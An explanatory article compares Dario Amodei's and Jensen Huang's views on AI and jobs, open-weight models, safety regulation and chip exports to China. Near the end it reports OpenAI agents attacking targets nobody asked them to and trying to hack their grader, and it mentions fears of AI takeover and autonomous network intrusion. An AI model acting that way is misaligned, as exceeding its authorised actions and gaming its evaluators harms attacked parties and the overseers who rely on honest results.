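Amodei gave his warning to Axios, an American news site, four weeks after the "tall tales" exchange. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, reported that he believed AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. That puts the deadline between May 2026 and May 2030.

The forecast is less precise than it sounds. It describes only what could happen, and Amodei gave no probability. The wording is Axios's paraphrase, and nobody defined an entry-level job. The closest statement in Amodei's own words is a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Some later accounts made the forecast more dramatic. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI could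 wipe out half of white-collar jobs, omitting "entry-level".

Amodei expected companies to move from using AI to help their staff to using it to replace them, perhaps within two years. According to Axios, he and others feared that employers would first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining workers. If that is right, hiring should drop well before mass layoffs begin.

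Huang replied on 11 June 2025 at a press briefing during the VivaTech conference in Paris. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, including about how dangerous AI is and who should build it. He accepted that AI would change everyone's work and make some jobs obsolete, but he expected it to create many others. "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people," he said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*).

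Huang also claimed that Amodei thought everyone would lose their jobs. Amodei had not said that. Even in his worst estimate, 80 percent of people would still have work. Anthropic replied that he had raised concerns about entry-level jobs in particular and stood by them.

### Why the answer depends on demand

The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it can do, but it can also make workers more productive, which encourages companies to hire. Amodei was thinking mostly of the first effect and Huang of the second. Which effect is larger depends on how much more work customers want once it takes less labour.

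Suppose a law firm employs 100 people to draft 10,000 contracts a year, and AI halves the labour each contract takes. Fifty people can now do the same work. If clients order 15,000 contracts, the firm needs 75 people, and if they order 20,000, it needs all 100. Employment therefore falls unless demand at least doubles. The more labour AI saves, the more demand has to grow to keep employment from falling, as the table shows for a firm that started with 100 workers.

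| Labour needed per contract | Workers needed if demand stays the same | If demand doubles | If demand grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| A tenth as much as before | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Clients usually order more because the price has fallen. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on all the savings, the price halves. Keeping everyone employed then requires a price elasticity of demand of at least 1, meaning roughly that each 1 percent cut in price brings in 1 percent more business. But if wages are only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by a quarter, and demand still has to double. The elasticity would then have to be about 2.4, which is high for the market for contracts.

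Huang's rule about productive companies can also hold for each company that adopts AI without holding for the industry as a whole. A law firm that becomes more productive may grow by taking clients from slower firms, which then lay people off.

*Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covers a July 2025 CNN interview in which Huang made an argument about the whole economy. He said productivity and employment had risen together over the last 60, 100 and 300 years because people kept thinking of new things to do with what they saved. He said productivity gains would lead to job losses only if "the world runs out of ideas". His argument rests on an assumption about demand that history supports over long periods. But Amodei was talking about five years, and one group of workers can do badly for a decade even if the economy adds jobs over a century.

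Amodei's scenario has demand growing. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, as he supposed, it would be 61 percent larger after five years. If AI also halved the labour needed for each unit of output, the economy would need about 80 percent as many workers as before, which is close to his figure of 20 percent without jobs. He never gave this calculation, and nobody knows whether AI will save that much labour, but it shows that very fast growth and mass unemployment can occur together if productivity rises faster than demand.

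Surveys of European companies give both men some support. Economists at the Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and services companies that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, though they saw no clear pattern in construction and trade. This fits Huang's rule, but the reason may be that growing companies have more money to spend on AI.

Genre and Parpais, also writing for the French central bank, analysed a survey of about 7,000 French firms from early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years and to moderately reduce employment, but they did not expect to cut their prices much. This weakens the optimistic version of the law firm example, because clients have little reason to order more contracts at the old price. New jobs would have to come from the extra money that the firms, their owners and their staff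 spent or invested.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on Amodei's warning comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that used the payroll firm ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

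Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent between 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category in 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the rest. The study's best-known figure is 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared.

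That growth made up for about two-thirds of the jobs that young people lost in exposed occupations, so their total employment fell by only 2 percent. This is partly what Huang predicted. But employment in every older age group was higher than in 2022, by 11 percent among workers aged 35 to 40.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations have not fallen behind their peers. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The problem among workers aged 22 to 25 doesn't show in those totals because that group makes up less than a tenth of the sample.

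The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they fired more. Workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave them, and this decline was no smaller than the one among workers with little exposure. The sequence Axios described would begin with a hiring slowdown like this one, although such a slowdown can also end without layoffs.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found more specific signs of AI's effect in Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. In occupations one standard deviation above average on this measure, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than 1 point lower for those over 50. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work.

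Interest rates do not explain this gap well. It kept growing long after rates had peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. It also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or computing occupations.

Education is a harder problem. The researchers found a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. When they adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had degrees, the gap halved to 9 points. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, or if the pandemic left them with weaker skills. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

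The exposed occupations had also begun to lose ground before ChatGPT, declining from the middle of 2020 after a pandemic boom. By November 2022 they were back to roughly where they were in 2018 and 2019 relative to the least exposed occupations, so the 18 points they have lost since then are more than a return to normal. Still, something other than ChatGPT started the decline, and that cause may have continued after November 2022.

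The biggest doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the national American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP data overrepresents larger companies, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey also complicate the comparison.

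The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services: 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. These industries employ many of the people Amodei was worried about. Most of the difference between the sources comes from education, health care and public administration.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, written in August 2026, states that the researchers could not yet definitively say whether AI caused the gap. A reasonable reading is that AI caused some of it, and probably more in offices than in the economy as a whole.

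### Evidence from other countries

French data show much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. It also found that fewer contracts were ending. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

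Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. That figure counts hires, not net job losses. A company can hire fewer people and employ just as many if fewer leave, and some of the people who did not get a permanent contract may have found temporary work.

Total employment at French companies that use AI heavily was not significantly different from that at other companies, which is awkward for both Huang and Amodei. If productive companies always hire more, the heavy users should have grown faster, and they had not. They had not shrunk either, although Amodei's forecast would eventually require them to.

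Remote work, rather than AI, may explain some of the fall in junior hiring. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office occupations fell 28 percent and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Companies may be less willing to hire beginners whom they would have to train remotely, which would reduce hiring in the same occupations even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that remote work explained little of the American gap, but Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more.

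Canada is the main exception. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring there, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. If something else is holding back youth hiring in Canada, it could also explain part of the decline in other countries.

Other studies are closer to the American and French results. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions research that found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and the United Kingdom, starting in 2022. An Irish government report, which Gizmodo covered, concluded that companies had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring and had displaced few existing workers.

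### How Amodei's account changed

Amodei repeated the forecast in September 2025, as Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) reported. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could leave a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

On 5 May 2026 Amodei sounded much more like Huang. Speaking in New York alongside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he brought up the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei suggested that human labour might work the same way. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would spend all their time on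 the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.

In the law firm example, this saves everyone's job only if demand grows tenfold. Amodei seemed aware of the difficulty. He said companies could do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources, and that the second choice "requires creativity". Huang had made nearly the same point about ideas ten months earlier. By then the two men mainly disagreed about speed. Amodei thought AI was advancing faster than any earlier technology and might disrupt the labour market before it could adjust.

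The softer tone ended in June, when Amodei argued that significant and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

A month later his own head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory cited evidence that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He also cited evidence that no occupation in the US government's classification had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that people with expertise got better results from it. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the following year, but he acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

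His findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer may work in a shop or stay at university, and neither counts as unemployment. But his findings are not compatible with AI already being a general substitute for human labour.

In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei denied that he had been too negative about AI, but he did not withdraw the figures he had given Axios. He said that his essays gave equal weight to risks and benefits, and that clips on social media made him sound gloomier than he was. Ma reports that he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a long-standing distrust of companies and governments. He also accepted that AI companies had yet to deliver on their big promises.

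### What could still happen by May 2030

The fastest version of Amodei's forecast was wrong, because unemployment did not reach 10 percent within a year. If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, most of the forecast rise would have to come in the last three years of the period.

The decline would also have to speed up a great deal for half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear by then. The closest available measure is employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, which fell 11 percent in the 43 months to June 2026. To reach half the 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall another 39 points in 47 months, more than three times the previous pace. That is possible, since companies can adopt a technology slowly at first and then quickly, and the payroll data mostly reflect decisions they made with weaker models than today's.

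Even losing half of the exposed jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 would probably not produce 10 percent unemployment. Workers that age make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022, so half of those jobs come to less than 3 percent of all employment. If they all disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to about 7 percent. Reaching 10 percent would also take large losses among older workers, who so far have not fallen behind. Layoffs of experienced people in exposed occupations would therefore be the clearest sign that Amodei's larger warning was coming true.

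Huang's claim is harder to test because he gave no figures and no deadline. If young people are still struggling in 2030, he can say that the new jobs are on their way. His statement that productive companies always hire more is already doubtful, given the French data, but his expectation that the economy will create enough other work has held up fairly well. To see whether it continues to, researchers will need to follow the young people whom companies turned away, because those companies' payroll records don't show what jobs they got instead or what those jobs paid.

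## Did Anthropic want to be the only company allowed to build advanced AI?

Nothing that Amodei or Anthropic has proposed in public would make Anthropic the only company allowed to build advanced AI, and the safety rules they asked for would have applied to Anthropic too. But those rules would suit a handful of large companies better than a challenger trying to join them, so a weaker version of the charge is more plausible. The rules would also be hardest on the most capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

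### The charge and the denial

Huang made this accusation on 11 June 2025, at the Paris briefing where he also rejected Amodei's jobs forecast. He said Amodei believed that "AI is so scary that only they should do it" and so expensive that nobody else should. He added that Amodei thought AI would take everyone's job, and that this explained why "they should be the only company building it". Nolan also quotes Huang arguing that AI should be developed in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

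Each part of this claim starts from something Amodei does think. He considers advanced AI dangerous, he had predicted that training it would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he had warned about its effect on jobs. But none of these views implies that only one company should be allowed to build it. The cost prediction was about who could afford to build AI and didn't imply that anyone should be kept out. Someone who considers AI dangerous can want safety inspections for every company building it, without wanting to limit the work to one company.

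Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. It said he wanted a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic, so that the public and policymakers would know about the models' capabilities and risks.

Amodei responded seven weeks later on the Big Technology Podcast. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said that Huang believes Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei said, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Huang doesn't mention control in Nolan's report, but if only one company could build AI, it would control the industry, so Kantrowitz's summary was fair.

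Amodei said Anthropic was trying to start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and its competitors feel pressure to copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a published commitment to take stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. Anthropic released the first one, and he said employees at other companies then used it to persuade their own managers. He also said Anthropic publishes its research on what happens inside models, even though that work sometimes has commercial value. This strategy depends on influencing other AI companies, so it would make little sense if he wanted Anthropic to be the only one.

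Anthropic is much less open about how it makes its models more capable. When Kantrowitz asked in the same interview why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei said Anthropic did not discuss that outside the company.

He also objected to being called a doomer, a dismissive label for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. His father had died of an illness that became far more curable within a few years, and he said this had taught him how much harm delay can do. He called the supposed proofs that nobody can make AI safe "gobbledygook". He was just as harsh about people with trillions of dollars at stake who wanted no regulation for ten years and accused anyone worried about safety of wanting control.

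In its response, Nvidia shifted the focus from what Amodei wanted to what his lobbying would do. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported on 1 August that the company said "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe and less democratic. Nvidia also said thousands of startups and developers were already making AI safer. In reply, Anthropic restated its support for export controls but did not address the point about open source.

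When Amodei called open source a "red herring" in the interview, he was answering a question about whether free models might take Anthropic's customers. He meant that customers care how good a model is, and that someone still has to pay to run a free one. The remark made him sound dismissive of open source, but he was not discussing whether open models are safe or whether the government should restrict them.

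### What had Anthropic proposed?

Anthropic's main proposal for regulating AI at home was less than four weeks old when Nvidia made its statement. It would have required the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit serious risks. Anthropic suggested that the rules might apply to developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and wanted smaller developers exempt. Axios (2025) quotes the company as calling rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because methods of testing models go out of date within months.

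This was a request for disclosure, which a company could meet without needing permission to release a model. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published their safety policies voluntarily. Requiring competitors to do the same would have given these three companies a small advantage, but it would not have given any of them a monopoly.

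Nvidia did not say which proposal amounted to regulatory capture against open source. The transparency plan applied to large developers whether or not they published their model weights. The Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had defended in April, exempted published weights. The chip controls held back DeepSeek, which publishes its models, but also Chinese developers of closed models.

Nvidia's warning fits Anthropic's later proposals better. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should regulate AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each large model for four dangers:

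- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

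Within a year, Anthropic had gone from opposing rigid standards to asking for binding ones. Amodei explained the change by saying that nobody could have written good tests in 2024, when the risks were still vague, but that Claude Mythos Preview had since shown exactly what a model could do to computer security. By then Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

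Both the 2025 and the 2026 proposals would have covered Anthropic, whose annual revenue Amodei put at around $4.5 billion in July 2025. FGS Global (2026), a consultancy, reported that Anthropic had models offline on 26 June after the government cited a weakness in one of them, Claude Fable 5, that let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block models, but it disputed how serious this flaw was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

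Public proposals cannot show what Amodei privately wants. He came closest to Huang's version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company". He also wants to stop authoritarian governments, above all China's, from building the most powerful AI first. Wanting Anthropic to lead and China to stay behind is very different from wanting no other company to build AI.

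### Would the rules favour large developers anyway?

Regulation that applies to every company can protect big ones from smaller competitors, even if nobody intends it to, because many of its costs are fixed. If testing a model costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.02 percent for one earning $50 billion.

Anthropic's 2026 framework exempts smaller developers. It covers a developer only if its models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

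The framework exempts developers mainly through its financial thresholds. A developer running 25,000 H100s at full speed would pass 10²⁵ operations in less than five days. But a startup with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt no matter how large a model it trained.

A company that has just passed the spending threshold has the most to lose. A new lab that raised enough money to spend $1.1 billion on research, but still had few customers, would face the same tests as OpenAI with less revenue to cover its expenses while it waited for the results.

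The exemption may not last, either. Anthropic notes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that it may then make sense to set a threshold based on what a model can do. This is reasonable as a safety measure, since a model can be dangerous however little money its developer has. But it would remove the protection for small companies that had caught up with the large ones, and if the rules ever work as Huang feared, this is probably how it will happen.

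### Open-weight models

The argument about open models became much more pressing in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that officials in Washington were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other organisations published an open letter defending open weights. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI soon signed too, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

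Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. In its statement of his position, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments and would only protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had "never been my goal". Officials were reportedly considering a ban, and a company trying to eliminate open models would have welcomed it.

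Even so, Anthropic had been arguing against powerful open models in Washington. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about the risks and that closed labs stood to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

Comparing Amodei's statement with Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), shows that the two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests.

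| Question | Nvidia and the other signatories | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Can a developer take back published weights? | No | No |
| What should happen about distillation? | Targeted action against unlawful copying only | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Does openness make AI safer? | It may, because more people can find and fix flaws | Unproven, so test each model before release |
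| Does wide access help attackers or defenders more? | Defenders, who need models as good as the attackers' | Possibly attackers, especially in biology |

The signatories draw their safety argument from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and find mistakes. Amodei had already questioned the comparison in the podcast interview, because someone who downloads a model gets billions of numbers and cannot read them like code.

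But outsiders can still learn a lot from the weights. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, explains that researchers who test a closed model mostly see only its final answers, so they cannot easily tell whether a change came from the model, the company's hidden instructions or a separate filter. With the weights, they can study the model alone. Anyone with the weights can also remove the filters and retrain the model, and the developer then doesn't know what people use it for.

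A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still restrict open ones more. Suppose two companies build equally capable models that can help with cyberattacks. One company keeps its model on its own servers, refuses dangerous requests and closes the accounts of people who keep making them. The other publishes its weights. A tester who considers these safeguards may well pass the closed model and fail the open one. If a dangerous model passes by mistake, the government can order a closed model offline, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Officials would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open models from the start.

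Whether this is unfair depends on whether the extra danger is real. If it is, the test measures what it should, and the closed companies' advantage is a side effect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but thought restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced models.

Testing open models is harder to justify if China does not take part. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and hopes Beijing would cooperate at least on biological weapons. Without that cooperation, an American company could fail a test and keep its weights private while a Chinese competitor published an equally dangerous model. Attackers would download the Chinese model, so the rule would heavily burden American open developers without making anyone much safer.

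Nvidia does not always follow Huang's advice to work in the open. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked on social media when Nvidia would open CUDA and its GPU drivers, and developers replied with lists of projects it had already opened. Huang's principle makes more sense as an argument that outsiders should be able to check AI models than as a rule that companies should publish everything. Anthropic also tried to let outsiders check models through its transparency proposals, though without giving them the weights.

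### Are the models dangerous enough to justify this?

Recent evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

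The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off their safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so the result is particularly relevant to open weights. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, criminals could use it this way. Companies could also use it to look for holes in their own networks, as the open letter argues, but they would have to find and repair the holes before someone else exploited them.

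*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks, although those who had it succeeded somewhat more often in four of the trial's five tasks. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot could already turn an amateur into a capable biologist. But the models were from mid-2025, far weaker than those of December 2026, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

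Amodei's main example of why open models might help attackers is biological. He fears that someone could weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The difference in speed is real, but the trial did not establish that the models of 2025 help novices complete the laboratory work. The network tests support him better, but people defending networks can also use the models and can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

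Neither result supports Huang's original charge. If AI is as dangerous as the network tests suggest, that is a reason to supervise everyone who builds it, including Anthropic.

### The calls for a slowdown

In the July 2025 interview, Amodei was angry at people who said he wanted to slow AI down. He said he was warning about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down. But he also said that if models became a few years more advanced and safety techniques did not improve, he would want the industry to "slow down a lot".

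Fourteen months later, Amodei decided that the time had come, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

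His plan had three parts:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access without waiting for its competitors. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now have such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. This partly answers Huang's complaint about the dark room, though the public still has to rely on what the evaluators report.

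Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies would gain most from stopping an Anthropic monopoly, all responded favourably. Employees of several labs had already published a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

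Huang disagreed within days. He and Amodei appeared at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei repeated his call and Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

In November Amodei described what a law might include, such as government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

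The endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis make Huang's charge about a single company look weaker, but not Sacks's charge, because several large companies can capture a regulator together. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult and would need government support. He also expected coordination to give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

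In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. He objected that the companies would have too much say, whereas Huang did not want them to slow down.

How much a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on who has to wait. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of another and the law imposes a three-month wait. If both labs must wait, the leader stays four months ahead. But if the law covers only models more capable than any already released, only the leader must wait, and its lead shrinks to one month. Such a law would hurt Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so Anthropic's position on it would be a fairer test of the company's motives than anything it said in 2025.

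## What did each company do in Washington after the first exchange?

Nvidia won almost every policy fight in 2025. It got the H20 back on sale in China and helped defeat a bill that would have given American buyers priority in buying its chips. Then it won permission to sell China the much better H200. Anthropic argued against both sales. In 2026 Congress moved towards Anthropic's position, and by 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

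### The return of the H20

In July 2025, three months after imposing the licence requirement, the Trump administration decided to allow H20 exports to China. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* links the reversal to Huang's lobbying of the president.

The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month. Anthropic liked most of it, including quicker permits for data centres, but objected to the H20 decision. The plan described denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security, and Anthropic thought the H20 sales would undermine that aim.

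Anthropic's case rested on memory speed. To write each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so a model with 40 gigabytes of weights can write at most 100 words a second for one user. An H100 calculates more than six times as fast but reads only about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits the same model to 84 words a second. The H20 loses this advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights serves all of them and calculation speed matters more. But reasoning models write a great deal before they answer, so Anthropic had good grounds for calling the H20 more useful than its calculation speed suggests.

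Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than Nvidia's H20. But it argued that Huawei could not make enough of them and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, so H20 sales would relieve a severe shortage. It also expected Beijing to keep trying to replace American chips whatever Washington let it buy, contrary to Nvidia's claim that sales keep China dependent. The administration stood by its decision to allow the sales, and opponents turned to Congress.

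### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

On 2 September 2025 senators published the GAIN AI Act as part of their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach measures that might not pass alone. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who later criticised Huang's remarks on smuggling, sponsored the GAIN AI Act.

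A chipmaker that wanted an export licence would have had to certify several things, which Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) lists:

- American customers had the chance to buy the chips first.
- There was no backlog of American orders.
- The export would not delay American orders or reduce the manufacturing capacity available for them.
- The foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms.
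- Foreign companies would not use the chips to undercut American competitors outside their home market.

If the company could not certify every point, the government would have had to refuse the licence. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) adds that the company would also have had to publish a notice of the sale and certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months.

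If a Chinese cloud company agreed to buy 10,000 H20s, Nvidia would publish a notice. If an American start-up wanted 2,000 of them, Nvidia would have to sell them to it first. Nvidia could apply for a licence for the other 8,000, provided it could make the remaining certifications. Few Americans would want H20s when they could buy better chips, so the right of first refusal alone would rarely have stopped a sale. The condition about manufacturing capacity could have stopped many more sales.

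The bill covered any chip with a speed score above 2,400, half the threshold in the 2022 rule. It also covered some slower chips, including the H20, because of their memory bandwidth.

Reports differ on which countries the bill covered. Tom's Hardware read the first text as applying to all foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, and banning exports of any chip that scored 4,800 or more. On that reading, Nvidia could not have sold an H100, which scores about 16,000, to a customer in Britain. Transformer and Brookings describe a narrower bill that applied to "countries of concern". Brookings counts about two dozen of these, including China with Hong Kong and Macau. Transformer says the group also included countries that host, or plan to host, a military or intelligence base linked to an adversary.

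In its most quoted statement on the GAIN AI Act, sent to Tom's Hardware on 4 September, Nvidia called the earlier Diffusion Rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" and said nobody should revive it. Nvidia was arguing that the bill would bring back similar restrictions. Its main complaint about the Diffusion Rule was that the rule limited sales to friendly countries, so the comparison is fair if the bill covered every foreign buyer but poor if it covered only countries of concern.

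### Does a sale to China cost someone else a chip?

Nvidia also said that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything and that selling H20s had "no impact" on its supply of other products, claims that would make the bill unnecessary if true.

Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told Transformer that the claim could not be true. For every Nvidia chip that TSMC had managed to make since 2022, he said, "there are many more customers willing to buy them". Any chip made for China would therefore have taken supply from a customer elsewhere, especially in the United States. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, added that Nvidia could have built more Blackwells instead of H20s, because the H20 and Nvidia's better chips had the same components and came from the same factories.

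Allen's argument depends on demand outside China exceeding supply. Suppose TSMC and its suppliers can produce 1 million chips in a quarter and customers outside China want 1.2 million. Those customers are 200,000 chips short, and if Nvidia uses some of that capacity to build 100,000 H20s, the shortage grows to 300,000. But if they want only 800,000 chips, Nvidia can build up to 200,000 H20s without reducing their supply.

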